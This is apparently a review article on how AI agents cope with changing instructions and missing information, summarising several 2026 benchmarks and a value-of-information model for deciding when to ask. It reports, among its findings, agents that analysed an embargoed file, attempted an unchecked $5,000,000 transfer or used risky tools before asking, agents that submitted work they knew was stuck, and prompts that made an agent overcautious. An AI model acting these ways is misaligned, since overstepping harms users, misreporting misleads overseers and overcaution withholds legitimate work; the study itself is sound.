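| Suspends a part | A quick look at Porto, then back to Lisbon | Lisbon returns after one answer |
| Starts a new task | A second stop after the conference | The price limit stays, and the dates change |

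The wording fits all four readings. A list of Porto hotels would look like a reasonable answer to any of them, so a misreading might not show until the user says "book the cheapest one". The user never withdrew "near the conference centre", but it can't apply to a hotel in another city.

In *When Instructions Change*, Yang (2026) lists ways a message can affect instructions. It can add an instruction, override one, revoke one, make a temporary exception to one, set a condition, repeat an instruction that already applies, or let one expire. Exceptions and revocations are easy to confuse. After "skip the table this once", the table should come back in the next reply, but after "stop using tables" it shouldn't.

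Yang also distinguishes omission, which is breaking an instruction that is still in force, from residue, which is following one that is no longer in force. Residue can be impossible to detect. If a user withdraws the rule "don't write in the first person", a reply without the word "I" doesn't show whether the model is still following the rule.

### Conversations built backwards

The most detailed test of changing requests dates from July 2026. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, describe what a user wants as a function with arguments. The function f is the job, such as finding a restaurant. The arguments C are its details, such as the city and the cuisine, and the user has revealed only some of them, R, so far. The request can then change in three ways:

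- **Reveal:** f and C stay the same and R grows ("I am vegan").
- **Revise:** a value in C changes, such as New York to Brooklyn.
- **Switch:** f changes and some arguments carry over, as when the user moves from finding a restaurant to booking a table.

It is expensive to write long conversations and work out the right answer to each. Tack and colleagues avoided this by starting with a task whose answer was known and building the conversation backwards from it:

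1. GPT-5.1 splits the task into a function and its arguments.
2. For each revision, it invents a wrong value that the user will state early and correct later.
3. For each switch, it invents an earlier task that shares some of the arguments.
4. A program spreads these events over the conversation so that, by the last message, the user is asking for exactly the original task.

The final answer can then be graded with the original test. The researchers also had GPT-5.1 check that details found only in the earlier task didn't change the answer to the final one.

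In the main experiment, each kind of change happened twice, in conversations of up to seven user messages. The tasks were 200 school maths problems (GSM8K), 100 database queries (BIRD-SQL), 100 difficult searches (BrowseComp+) and 50 software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified). The table gives the percentage correct when the model received the whole task in one message, and then the percentage when the request changed during the conversation.

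| Model | Maths | Database | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
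| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

The maths results are the most striking. The models could solve nearly all of these problems when they got them in one message, but all nine lost between 16 and 22 points in the conversations. Stronger models would normally lose less, so such a uniform loss is a little suspicious and may mean that some of the conversations were confusing or faulty. The other columns rest on smaller samples, and Gemini's fall from 86 to 84 on software is a difference of one task.

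Conversation length doesn't explain the loss. GPT-5.1 scored 87.0% on maths in four-message conversations with one change of each kind. It scored 87.5% with three more messages that only repeated earlier ones, but 82.0% in seven-message conversations with two changes of each kind. Extra reasoning didn't help either, since GPT-5.1 scored 83.0% on these conversations without it.

### Which changes do the harm

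Tack and colleagues also tested each kind of change separately. These are the results for GPT-5.5.

| Changes | Maths | Database | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one message) | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Two of each | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Plain corrections did little damage. Switching tasks did the most damage on maths and database queries, probably because the model has to drop the old question while keeping some of its details.

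Revealing details gradually lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 3 points on maths but by 19 on search. A model can redo a sum when the last number arrives. But a search agent that starts with half the clues may fill its context with pages about the wrong candidates, and those pages remain when the other clues arrive. This explanation is plausible, but the 19-point figure is not very reliable. GPT-5.1 lost only 4 points in the same test, and GPT-5.5 scored higher with all six changes than with only the two reveals.

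The zeros on software have a different cause. GPT-5.1 and some of the other agents used up their tool calls and timed out. An agent could make 100 calls per user message, and it received the next message only when it submitted its work. Most calls were for searching and reading files, and fewer than 4 in 100 ran or edited code. GPT-5.1 scored 50% with reveals and 62% with revisions, but 0% whenever the task switched.

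A zero here means the agent didn't finish within the limit. It doesn't show that the agent misread all 50 requests. The limit also differed between models. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 got 200 calls per message because they tended to hit the limit, and DeepSeek lost nothing. GPT-5.1 might also have finished some tasks with 200 calls.

### Tracking the intention and acting on it

An agent can fail after a switch because it has lost track of what the user wants, or because the old conversation distracts it even though it knows what the user wants. Tack and colleagues tried to separate these causes by adding two kinds of recap to GPT-5.5's database conversations.

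In the first, the model received a fixed instruction to list all the conditions that applied before answering, so it still had to find them itself. In the second, the simulator supplied a correct list. For example, when the user said "instead of listing them, I want the count", the simulator's recap added that the goal was to count female customers born before 1950 and from the district of Sokolov.

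Both recaps helped. With two switches, the correct recap raised the score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the same tasks were given in one message. This suggests that about two thirds of the loss came from failing to track the intention and the rest from failing to act on it. The loss from failing to act is only five queries, so its size is uncertain. But GPT-5.5 stayed below 80% in every scenario, even with a correct restatement at every turn, and Laban and colleagues had also found that an old conversation still hurt performance after a full recap.

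Another test directly measured how well GPT-5.1 tracked what the user wanted. After each message in a maths conversation, GPT-5.1 had to state the user's current request, and another model marked the answer. GPT-5.1 was right at least 96% of the time when the user revealed or revised details, but only 89% of the time when the user switched tasks once and 82% when they switched twice.

The simulated user made changes easier to track than they would be in practice. Most messages began with a phrase that identified the kind of change, such as "Wait, I need to correct that" or "Wait, I forgot to mention". "What about Porto?" has no such phrase. The experiment therefore shows how models handle changes that the user mostly announces, but provides much less evidence of how well they choose between interpretations.

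Training on such conversations can help. After fewer than 50 training steps on maths problems with changing requests, the small model Qwen3-4B improved from 64% to 76% on them, and its score on ordinary problems didn't fall.

### Requirements that replace earlier ones

Users also set standing requirements, such as "don't use any pronouns", and later replace them. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eleven models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-oss-120B and Llama 3.3 70B, handle this in 50-turn conversations. At each turn, another model judged whether the reply met every requirement then in force.

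| Requirements | Average fall in accuracy, first to last turn |
|---|---|
| One, kept throughout | 26% |
| Three, all given at the start | 38% |
| One at the start, two added later | 63% |
| A random mixture of adding and replacing | 27% |

When the user replaced a requirement every five or ten turns, average accuracy jumped back to its first-turn level with each replacement, then often fell faster than it had after the first turn. So replacing a requirement clears accumulated error much as an absolute command does.

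Adding requirements has no such effect. Part of the 63% is unavoidable, because the model had one requirement to meet at the start and three at the end. But after receiving the third, models did worse than when they received all three together, so the spacing also matters. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, tested 14 models on requirements added over several turns, and even the strongest met all of them on fewer than half of the tasks that a program could check. They attribute this mainly to the difficulty of satisfying several requirements at once.

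*SEQUOR*'s figures may overstate how well models handle replaced instructions, because the judge checked only the requirements in force. If a user replaced "write in capitals" with "don't use any pronouns", for example, a reply that avoided pronouns but was still in capitals would pass.

Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *One Battle After Another*, introduced EvolIF, a benchmark in which a simulated user adds, changes and removes requirements, switches topics and returns to old ones. The conversation ends after three failed turns in a row. GPT-5 met every current requirement in 66.40% of its turns, Gemini 3 Pro in 60.81%, and the other eight models in 39% to 55%. These scores combine all the kinds of change, so they don't show how much replacing a requirement lowers performance.

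After a failed turn, GPT-5 succeeded on the next one only 29% of the time, and no other model did better. These rates understate the models' ability to recover, because every conversation continues until the model fails three turns in a row, which guarantees at least two failed recoveries. A model may also fail repeatedly because a difficult requirement, such as an exact length, still applies.

To remedy both omission and residue, Yang trained Qwen3 models to begin their reasoning by listing the user's instructions and whether each still applied. The training also penalised replies that followed lapsed instructions. The 32-billion-parameter model gained an average of 12.7 points across five benchmarks. In *SEQUOR* conversations with three fixed requirements, its accuracy fell by 3 points over the first 30 turns, compared with 32.5 before training. Because those requirements never changed,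 this result shows better retention of old instructions but does not measure how the model handles changed ones.

### Texts that still describe what they replaced

Residue can also appear in the wording of a revised text. In an example from *AFVE-Bench*, a user wants a developer guide to describe a new login method instead of an old one. The model describes the new method correctly but begins, "Unlike the earlier persistent-login approach". The comparison doesn't help readers who never saw the first draft.

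The benchmark has 192 conversations in English and Chinese in which the user asks for a text to take a new approach. Eleven models wrote the texts in July 2026, and human annotators read them. Where the user had earlier requested the old approach, 25.5% of the revised texts still showed it. Even among texts that fully adopted the new approach, 19.8% still showed the old one, nearly always by contrasting it with the new one. This second rate ranged from 5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 33% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, with GPT-5 at 12% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 24%.

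The more likely cause is a habit of explaining an idea by contrast with whatever alternative is in the context, rather than the user's earlier request. Among texts that adopted the new approach, the rate was almost the same, at 19.3%, when the user had never asked for the old one. The background material in every conversation, including these, mentioned the old approach as an option.

Traces of the old approach tend to remain after further editing. Of 413 conversations in which the first revised text showed the old approach, 272 still had it in the next version. A user who doesn't want the text to compare the new approach with the old one may need to ask the agent to remove the comparison.

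### New instructions while the agent is working

Agents on long tasks may receive a new instruction before finishing the last one. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted web agents about 60% of the way through each of 165 tasks to add, correct or withdraw a detail. When the user added a detail, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 44% and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 38%. DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Large 3 and a Qwen3 model completed 23% to 30%. These figures reflect the difficulty of the tasks as well as the interruption. Most successes came within ten actions, so agents that could use the new information usually did so quickly.

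For a household robot, the right response also depends on where it is and what it is doing. In *CIRRA*, Zhang, Nan and colleagues (2026) distinguish four responses to a new instruction. The robot can fit the new job into its current plan, leave it until afterwards, interrupt the plan, or ask what the user means. If the robot is clearing the kitchen table, "throw away the bottle in the kitchen" fits into the current work, while "throw away the bottle in the bedroom" can wait.

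Planning systems often ask a language model to rewrite the whole plan, which can lose steps or change their order. CIRRA, published in October 2026, keeps the existing plan fixed and works as follows:

1. A language model checks that each requested action matches one of the robot's skills and has a definite location. If not, the robot asks the user and offers possible answers.
2. Rules look for a part of the plan in which the robot will already be at that location.
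3. The model checks the new step for conflicts with the steps there and chooses the best position among them.

The researchers tested CIRRA on CHIRP, a set of 120 written episodes. Many come in pairs with almost identical wording but different correct responses, so a system that ignores what the robot is doing must get one of each pair wrong. Using Qwen3-8B, CIRRA chose the right response in 74.2% of episodes. The same model scored 59.2% when it simply picked one of the four responses, and the best system that rewrote the plan scored 44.2%. One of the rewriting systems dropped or reordered waiting steps in 84 of the 120 episodes.

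CIRRA's advantage in choosing a response depends on the model. With Qwen3-32B, CIRRA scored 91.6%, compared with 87.5% when the model chose directly. The correct answers followed the same principles as CIRRA's rules, which favours CIRRA. The evidence for leaving the existing plan alone is stronger. CIRRA fitted the new job into the plan in 75% of the episodes that called for this, and every resulting schedule was correct. The best system that rewrote the plan produced a correct schedule in 15% of those episodes.

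A robot that stops at the wrong moment may drop what it is holding, so CIRRA labels each step as one the robot can interrupt at once, only at a safe point, or not at all. In 125 trials on a humanoid robot, CIRRA always interrupted at the right moment, while the other systems did so at most 52% of the time. The other systems didn't have these labels, so the result is stronger evidence for the labels than for CIRRA's planning method.

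### Corrections that may be wrong

It is reasonable for an agent to defer to the user's latest message about what they want, but users can be wrong about facts. Unlike the instruction "make the logo 200 pixels wide," the statement "the logo was 200 pixels wide before" is a claim that the agent can check in the file's history.

*Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, October 2026) studies such claims using GAVA, a set of hand-written rules for an agent in a text-based household game. When a user says that an object is somewhere else, the agent can accept the claim, reject it, go and look, or ask the user. GAVA compares the expected penalty for each option. Let p be the probability that the claim is true. If either kind of mistake carries a penalty of 1, the expected penalty is 1 − p for accepting and p for rejecting. In the paper's example, the penalty is 0.25 for asking and 0.10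 for looking, and both are certain to settle the question. The last column applies the same penalties to a more reliable user.

| Response | Expected cost if p = 0.5 | Expected cost if p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Reject | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Ask | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Look | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the example, the user says that a saltshaker is in a certain cabinet, and the agent doesn't know whether this is true. It opens the closed cabinet, finds a glass bottle and a plate but no saltshaker, and rejects the correction. If the user were right 95% of the time, the agent should believe them without checking.

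The experiment favoured checking because half of the corrections were false, surely a higher share than most users would make. Even so, GAVA saved roughly half an action per correction, compared with always checking, when it also used statistics on where objects are usually kept. It made four wrong decisions out of 340 in one test and four out of 308 in another. It showed no clear gain over a version that could ask the user but couldn't look.

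The study involved no language model and no real people. The agent completed every task under every method, even when it treated everything it was told as true, so a false correction led only to some extra searching. Accepting a false correction would be more serious if the agent were about to delete a file.

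## Whether agents notice missing information and ask

An agent can find out whether a saltshaker is in a cabinet by opening it. But some missing facts exist only in the user's head, so the agent has to ask. Suppose a user who belongs to two teams says "send the report to the team". The agent can go wrong in three ways:

- It doesn't notice the gap. It finds one of the teams in the address book and sends the report there.
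- It notices the gap and guesses. It sees both teams and picks the larger one.
- It asks a poor question, such as "Could you tell me more about your request?", which gives the user no idea what is missing.

An agent that notices missing information and guesses may only need to be told that questions are welcome, but that won't help an agent that doesn't notice anything is missing.

Records of real use don't easily show which failure is most common. Models seldom asked for clarification in the chat logs that Shaikh and colleagues analysed, but the logs don't show how often they should have. Researchers therefore leave out information on purpose, so that they know what is missing and what the user would have answered.

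### Creating a gap

Pu, Lee and colleagues (*LHAW*, 2026) built 285 underspecified tasks from clear tasks in three existing tests. The tests cover office work (TheAgentCompany), software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) and the use of many software tools (MCP-Atlas).

1. A language model lists the pieces of information in the instruction. It scores each one from 0 to 1 for criticality (whether a wrong value would ruin the task) and guessability (whether the agent could work it out). Pieces with a high value of criticality × (1 − guessability) are the best ones to remove.
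2. The model rewrites the instruction without one or two of these pieces.
3. Agents attempt the new task several times. If they always fail, the gap is "outcome-critical". If they sometimes succeed and the results vary, it is "divergent", and if they reliably succeed, it is "benign".
4. A simulated user holds the original instruction and answers questions about the missing pieces. It tells the agent to use its own judgment on anything else.

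The trials in step 3 are necessary because a language model sometimes treats information as missing when an agent could easily infer it. One of the rewritten tasks omits the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings, but it still names the attendance and salary files and requires a column headed "Total Earnings", so a competent agent hardly needs to ask.

Removing information from an instruction can also create a different task that makes sense. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that lists every user has followed the instruction. The researchers use another model to find these cases so they can discard them.

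Pu and colleagues sort the missing information into four kinds.

| Kind | Example | What the agent doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Write the summary" | Who will read it, and how long it should be |
| Constraint | "List top customers" | Whether to rank them by revenue or by number |
| Input | "Use the latest dataset" | Which dataset, and where it is |
| Context | "Send the report to the team" | Which team |

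The benchmark deletes information, but vague wording may be harder for agents to handle. In a separate check on office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of tasks when a detail was missing and 19.2% when a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced it. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents can notice a missing detail more easily, but tend to guess confidently at what a vague phrase means. People's short instructions contain many vague phrases, so the main results may understate the problem.

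### What agents gain by asking

The table shows the results on 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, published in February 2026. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Full instruction | Gap, no questions | Gap, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
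| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking recovered more than half of the loss for the GPT and Claude models, and a little under half for the two Gemini models. The scores of 100% are less impressive because the researchers kept only tasks that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had already solved. The gains came mostly from tasks with outcome-critical gaps, where Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 14% to 70%. On the 20 tasks with benign gaps, GPT-5.2 fell from 95% to 85% when it could ask, a difference of only two tasks.

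The same model may ask often in one kind of work and rarely in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of its attempts on MCP-Atlas but in only 11% on software repair. Its software repair score was 79% with or without questions. Gemini 3 Flash never asked during software repair. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its software repair attempts, and its score rose from 69% to 91%.

Some of GPT-5.2's gain on software may be due to chance. Without asking questions, it scored exactly 0% on the outcome-critical gaps and 100% on all the others, which suggests that Pu and colleagues used those same runs to classify the gaps. If so, it would probably have done better on some of the failed tasks on a second try, even without asking questions.

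### Agents with no way to ask

*AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, February 2026) tested agents that operate phone apps, using 240 tasks at four levels of clarity.

| Level | What the user asks for |
|---|---|
| Detailed | The full order, with the steps to take in the app |
| Standard | A Filet-O-Fish meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice |
| Incomplete | A Filet-O-Fish meal |
| Ambiguous | A hamburger meal |

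AutoGLM, a model trained to operate phones, completed 65.2% of the detailed tasks and none of the ambiguous ones. But it ran in its own software, which gave it no way to ask the user anything, so the result can't show whether it would have noticed the missing information.

Guessing was also almost certain to fail, because Sun and colleagues deliberately gave the simulated user preferences that differed from the app's default settings. For example, if the app selects ordinary Coke, the user wants Coke Zero. This stops an agent from succeeding by accident, but real users often do want the default, so an agent that guesses would do better with them.

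Results from Fairy, an agent that can ask questions, are better evidence of how much asking helps. Running on GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, Fairy completed 26.2% of the tasks with missing information. When the researchers reran the completed tasks with questions turned off, it failed all of them.

Even agents that could ask questions recovered few of the hidden details by asking. On average, Qwen3-VL-8B recovered 2.4% of them, UI-TARS-7B recovered 12.0%, and Fairy, the best of the agents tested, recovered 17.7%.

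### Gaps that appear during the work

An agent often can't tell what information is missing until it has started the task. For example, if someone asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a racing database, the agent has to search the database to find that nothing there defines "quick".

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, April 2026) contains 300 tasks of this kind, half on databases and half on software. Each task has three to five gaps, such as missing details, ambiguous requests or contradictions. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps by asking when it could explore the databases, but 11% when it had only the written task. Showing an agent an instruction and asking whether anything is missing would therefore leave out most of the difficulty.

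Llama 3.3 70B plays the user. It compares each question with a list of the gaps and returns either the missing information or the words "irrelevant question". The score has two parts:

- Precision: P = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked
- Recall: R = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps

Ask-F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR ÷ (P + R), so it is low if either is low. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that never asks also gains nothing, because it resolves no gaps.

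These are the results on the database tasks. A model again had three attempts at each one.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |

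The models passed 67% to 85% of software tasks when they had full information, and 1% to 9% when they had to ask for what was missing. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much about ordinary programming that they follow common practice even when the project needs something else.

The pass rates make the models look worse at asking than they are. An agent must resolve every gap to pass, because the researchers chose gaps that it couldn't fill by guessing. If an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each gap, independent of the others, it has only a 14% chance of resolving all four gaps in a task (0.61⁴). Recall is a better measure of how often it asks about what is missing. Precision can also understate the models' ability, because a sensible question about a detail that isn't on the list counts as irrelevant.

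Trinh and colleagues conclude that each model family fails in its own consistent way, but *LHAW* casts doubt on this. In *LHAW*, GPT-5.2 asked more than any other model and the Gemini models asked too little. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, the GPT models rarely asked, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked many poorly aimed questions about databases. Both results could be right, since the model versions and tasks differ, but it would be a mistake to choose a model on the assumption that GPT models ask too much.

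### Noticing a problem and carrying on

Low recall doesn't show whether an agent missed a gap or noticed it and guessed. To find out, Trinh and colleagues had a language model judge classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs, with little sign that they had detected a gap, while Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often. In 45% of the failures the judge labelled "alignment", Claude recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

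In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, and the agent should carry out one but refuse or ask about the other. For example, one user asks the agent to save the boarding pass for booking STN-48291 to a folder. The other user leaves out the booking number, and the inbox contains several boarding passes.

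An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero. The table gives scores on missing details, ambiguous actions and all eight kinds of problem in the benchmark, which also include failed tools and conflicting evidence.

| Model | Missing detail | Ambiguous action | All eight kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 33.3% | 59.5% |
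| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 50.0% | 59.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9% | 36.7% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 33.3% | 52.5% |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 53.3% | 47.8% |

No model reached 60% overall. Each model ran each task only once, and only 30 pairs had ambiguous actions, so small differences mean little. The strongest models of December 2026 came out too late for this test.

Some of the problems appeared only while the agent was working, for example as a warning in a file. In 74% of the failures on such tasks, the evidence was in the agent's context before the agent went ahead. That doesn't prove the agent noticed it, but in one case GPT-5.4 clearly did. It told the user that a file was confidential and under embargo, then analyzed the contents.

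If agents notice more than they act on, a firmer instruction might help. The researchers added prompts urging restraint to three of the models. With the stronger prompt, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 44.0% to 75.1% on tasks where it should have held back, and fell only 7 points on tasks where it should have acted. Its paired score rose from 40.1% to 62.9%, higher than any model achieved without such a prompt.

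Claude Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and the same prompt made it too cautious. It held back correctly on 92.9% of the tasks, up from 79.0%, but its score on the tasks it should have carried out fell from 76.1% to 56.4%, and its paired score fell by 8 points. Telling an agent to ask if it is unsure can therefore help or hurt, depending on the agent.

### Safe by luck

In another pair, the user has a draft email listing some songs. In the clear version, the user tells the agent to update the list and save the email without sending it. In the ambiguous version, the user tells the agent to "finalize" the draft, which could mean saving or sending it.

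In one case study that Liu and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.7 took "finalize" to mean saving an email and never mentioned that it could also mean sending it. Nothing went wrong, but the researchers call this "safety-by-luck" because the agent hadn't recognised the ambiguity and happened to choose the less risky reading. If it misses the ambiguity again, it could send the next email instead.

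*AgentAbstain* counts saving the draft as a failure, which is a little harsh. A saved draft is easy to change, and an agent that saved it and told the user "I haven't sent it yet" would arguably be more helpful than one that stopped to ask. But Opus would deserve credit only if it saved the draft because sending is hard to reverse, and the result alone doesn't show its reason.

Outside circumstances can also prevent harm when an agent fails to ask. When one user requested a transfer of $5,000,000 from a personal bank account, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B all tried to send it without checking with the user. The transfers failed only because the account held $4,825.33. A test that looked only at the final balance would have given all three models a perfect score for caution.

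### Poor questions

An agent that notices a gap and decides to ask can still ask badly. In *AmbiBench*, Sun and colleagues mark down four kinds of question:

- The agent asks for something the user has already said.
- It asks about a detail that the user has no preference on.
- It asks "Which one would you like?" without giving the options.
- It asks for approval of a trivial step, such as pressing a confirm button.

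The agents mostly avoided these faults. Qwen3-VL-8B's questions were acceptable 88.9% of the time but recovered almost none of the missing information. Fairy's were acceptable 73.7% of the time and recovered much more. An agent can get a high acceptable rate by rarely asking, so the rate means little without a count of the missing details its questions recovered.

In *LHAW*, Pu and colleagues had a language model look for faults in every trial where an agent asked a question. A trial could have several faults.

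| Model | Asked too much | Asked too little | Badly put question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 21% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 25% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15% | 25% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8% | 31% | 45% |

GPT-5.2 was the most likely to ask too much and Gemini 3 Flash the most likely to ask too little. The figures for asking too little must be underestimates, because they leave out every trial in which the agent never asked. This matters most for the Gemini models, which asked in the fewest trials.

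The last column is harder to trust, because the judge found fault with 97% of one model's trials and is probably too strict. Its most common complaint was that the agent had put several questions into one. That can confuse a user, but "Which team, and by email or chat?" seems reasonable and saves a turn.

Agents also ask for information they don't need. In one of the *AgentAbstain* tasks, the user had given a full order number, but Claude Opus 4.7 still asked for the customer's account number before it would proceed. How much such a question burdens the user depends on how busy they are and when it arrives.

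### When dialogue makes the result worse

Even a relevant question can lead to a worse result. *DRIFT-BENCH*, published in February 2026, compares agents with and without the chance to clarify faulty requests. Each request has one of four faults, which are an unclear goal, a missing detail, ambiguous wording, or a false premise.

Clarification helped every model on operating-system and database tasks. The figures below are the gains in percentage points for six models. They exclude GPT-5.2, whose results differ between two parts of the paper.

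| Fault | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | 11.5 | 22.6 |
| Ambiguous wording | 9.7 | 21.3 |
| False premise | 4.7 | 17.3 |
| Unclear goal | 1.5 | 27.0 |

Asking about missing details improved results most reliably, probably because the agent can put the answer straight into the command it was about to run.

On tasks that used online services through an API (a fixed format in which programs send each other requests), clarification made results worse, with a drop of about 25% when the wording was ambiguous. The paper gives two causes. After a conversation with the user, some agents stopped writing requests in the exact format the service required, even for tools they had used correctly before. Others treated an ordinary technical error as something the user had to resolve, and gave up when they could have tried again.

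These failures have little to do with the quality of the questions, because an agent could ask the right question, receive a clear answer and still send a badly formatted request. Unexpectedly, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS 120B also scored about 9% to 10% higher on the API tasks with ambiguous wording and no clarification than with the original instructions. Either some of the rewritten tasks were easier or the scores are noisy, so the exact size of the drop deserves little weight.

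The benchmark also varies the user's personality. Averaged over seven models, agents succeeded about 70% of the time with impulsive users who made quick decisions, but only 57% with users who avoided commitment. Even a good question may not help the agent if the user gives a vague reply such as "let's keep our options open."

When operating-system and database tasks involved risky tools and had a missing detail or a false premise, more than 70% of the time agents used a risky tool before asking for clarification.

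### Gaps in ordinary tasks

Researchers planted all of these gaps, but ordinary tasks also contain unintended ones. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of unintended gaps in OSWorld, a widely used test in which agents operate a desktop computer. If an instruction has several reasonable readings, an agent may choose a different one on each run and succeed only sometimes.

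The researchers rewrote the instructions to spell out what counted as success, then ran every task three times. In other tests, the agent could retry a failed attempt up to five times, with or without a simulated user explaining what was wrong. The table shows how often each model succeeded on all three runs, as of April 2026.

| Model | Original | Clearer instructions | Retries, no explanation | Retries with explanation |
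|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

Clarifying the instructions at the start helped GPT-5 and Claude slightly more than allowing up to five blind retries. Kimi's gain from clearer instructions was too small to rule out chance. Kimi benefited far more from an explanation after it had failed, perhaps because some misreadings are hard to predict before a particular agent makes them.

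Part of the improvement is better overall performance, since GPT-5's average success on a single run also rose, from 57.6% to 68.1%. The rewritten instructions drew on the program that grades the tasks, so they specified what the grader checked for, which may not be what a typical user would mean by the original words. The simulated user also drew on that program when it explained a failure. Feedback from a real user who just says "that's not right" is much closer to a retry with no explanation.

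## Deciding between asking and acting

Prompts that urge agents to hold back when in doubt can help one model and make another too hesitant, partly because doubt alone is a poor reason to ask. An agent can be very unsure about a choice that hardly matters, or slightly unsure about one that could do serious damage. It also has to weigh the harm a mistake would do against the burden of asking.

Decision theory combines these in the value of information, which is the expected utility of the agent's best action after it hears the answer minus the expected utility of its best action now. Ronald Howard's 1966 article "Information Value Theory" is an early and much-cited account.

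Let b(θ) be the probability that the agent gives to a reading θ, and U(θ, a) the utility of action a if that reading is correct. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

V(now) = max over a of Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

If it asks a question first, it can choose a different action for each possible answer y:

V(after asking) = Σ P(y) × [max over a of Σ b(θ | y) × U(θ, a)]

The value of information is V(after asking) − V(now), and the agent should ask if this outweighs the drawbacks of asking. In theory the value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer and act as it would have anyway. It is zero if every possible answer leads to the same action. For example, before the first reduction in a logo's width, it is pointless to ask "20% of the current width or of the original?" because both readings give the same result.

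### A worked example

Suppose an agent assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two readings of an instruction. Answering a question would take the user 1 unit of effort and settle which reading is correct. The table shows the expected loss from each choice.

| Choice | A wrong guess costs 2 to put right | A wrong guess can't be undone and costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the likelier reading | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 |
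| Ask first | 1 | 1 |

The agent is equally unsure in both cases, but it should act in the first, where the value of information is 0.6, and ask in the second, where the value is 6.

More generally, let p be the probability of the likelier reading, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of a question. The agent should ask if (1 − p) × L > c, which means

p < 1 − c ÷ L

If a wrong guess is 20 times as bad as asking, the agent should ask unless it is at least 95% sure. The threshold drops to 50% if a wrong guess is only twice as bad. An agent choosing between two readings should then never ask, because the likelier reading always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

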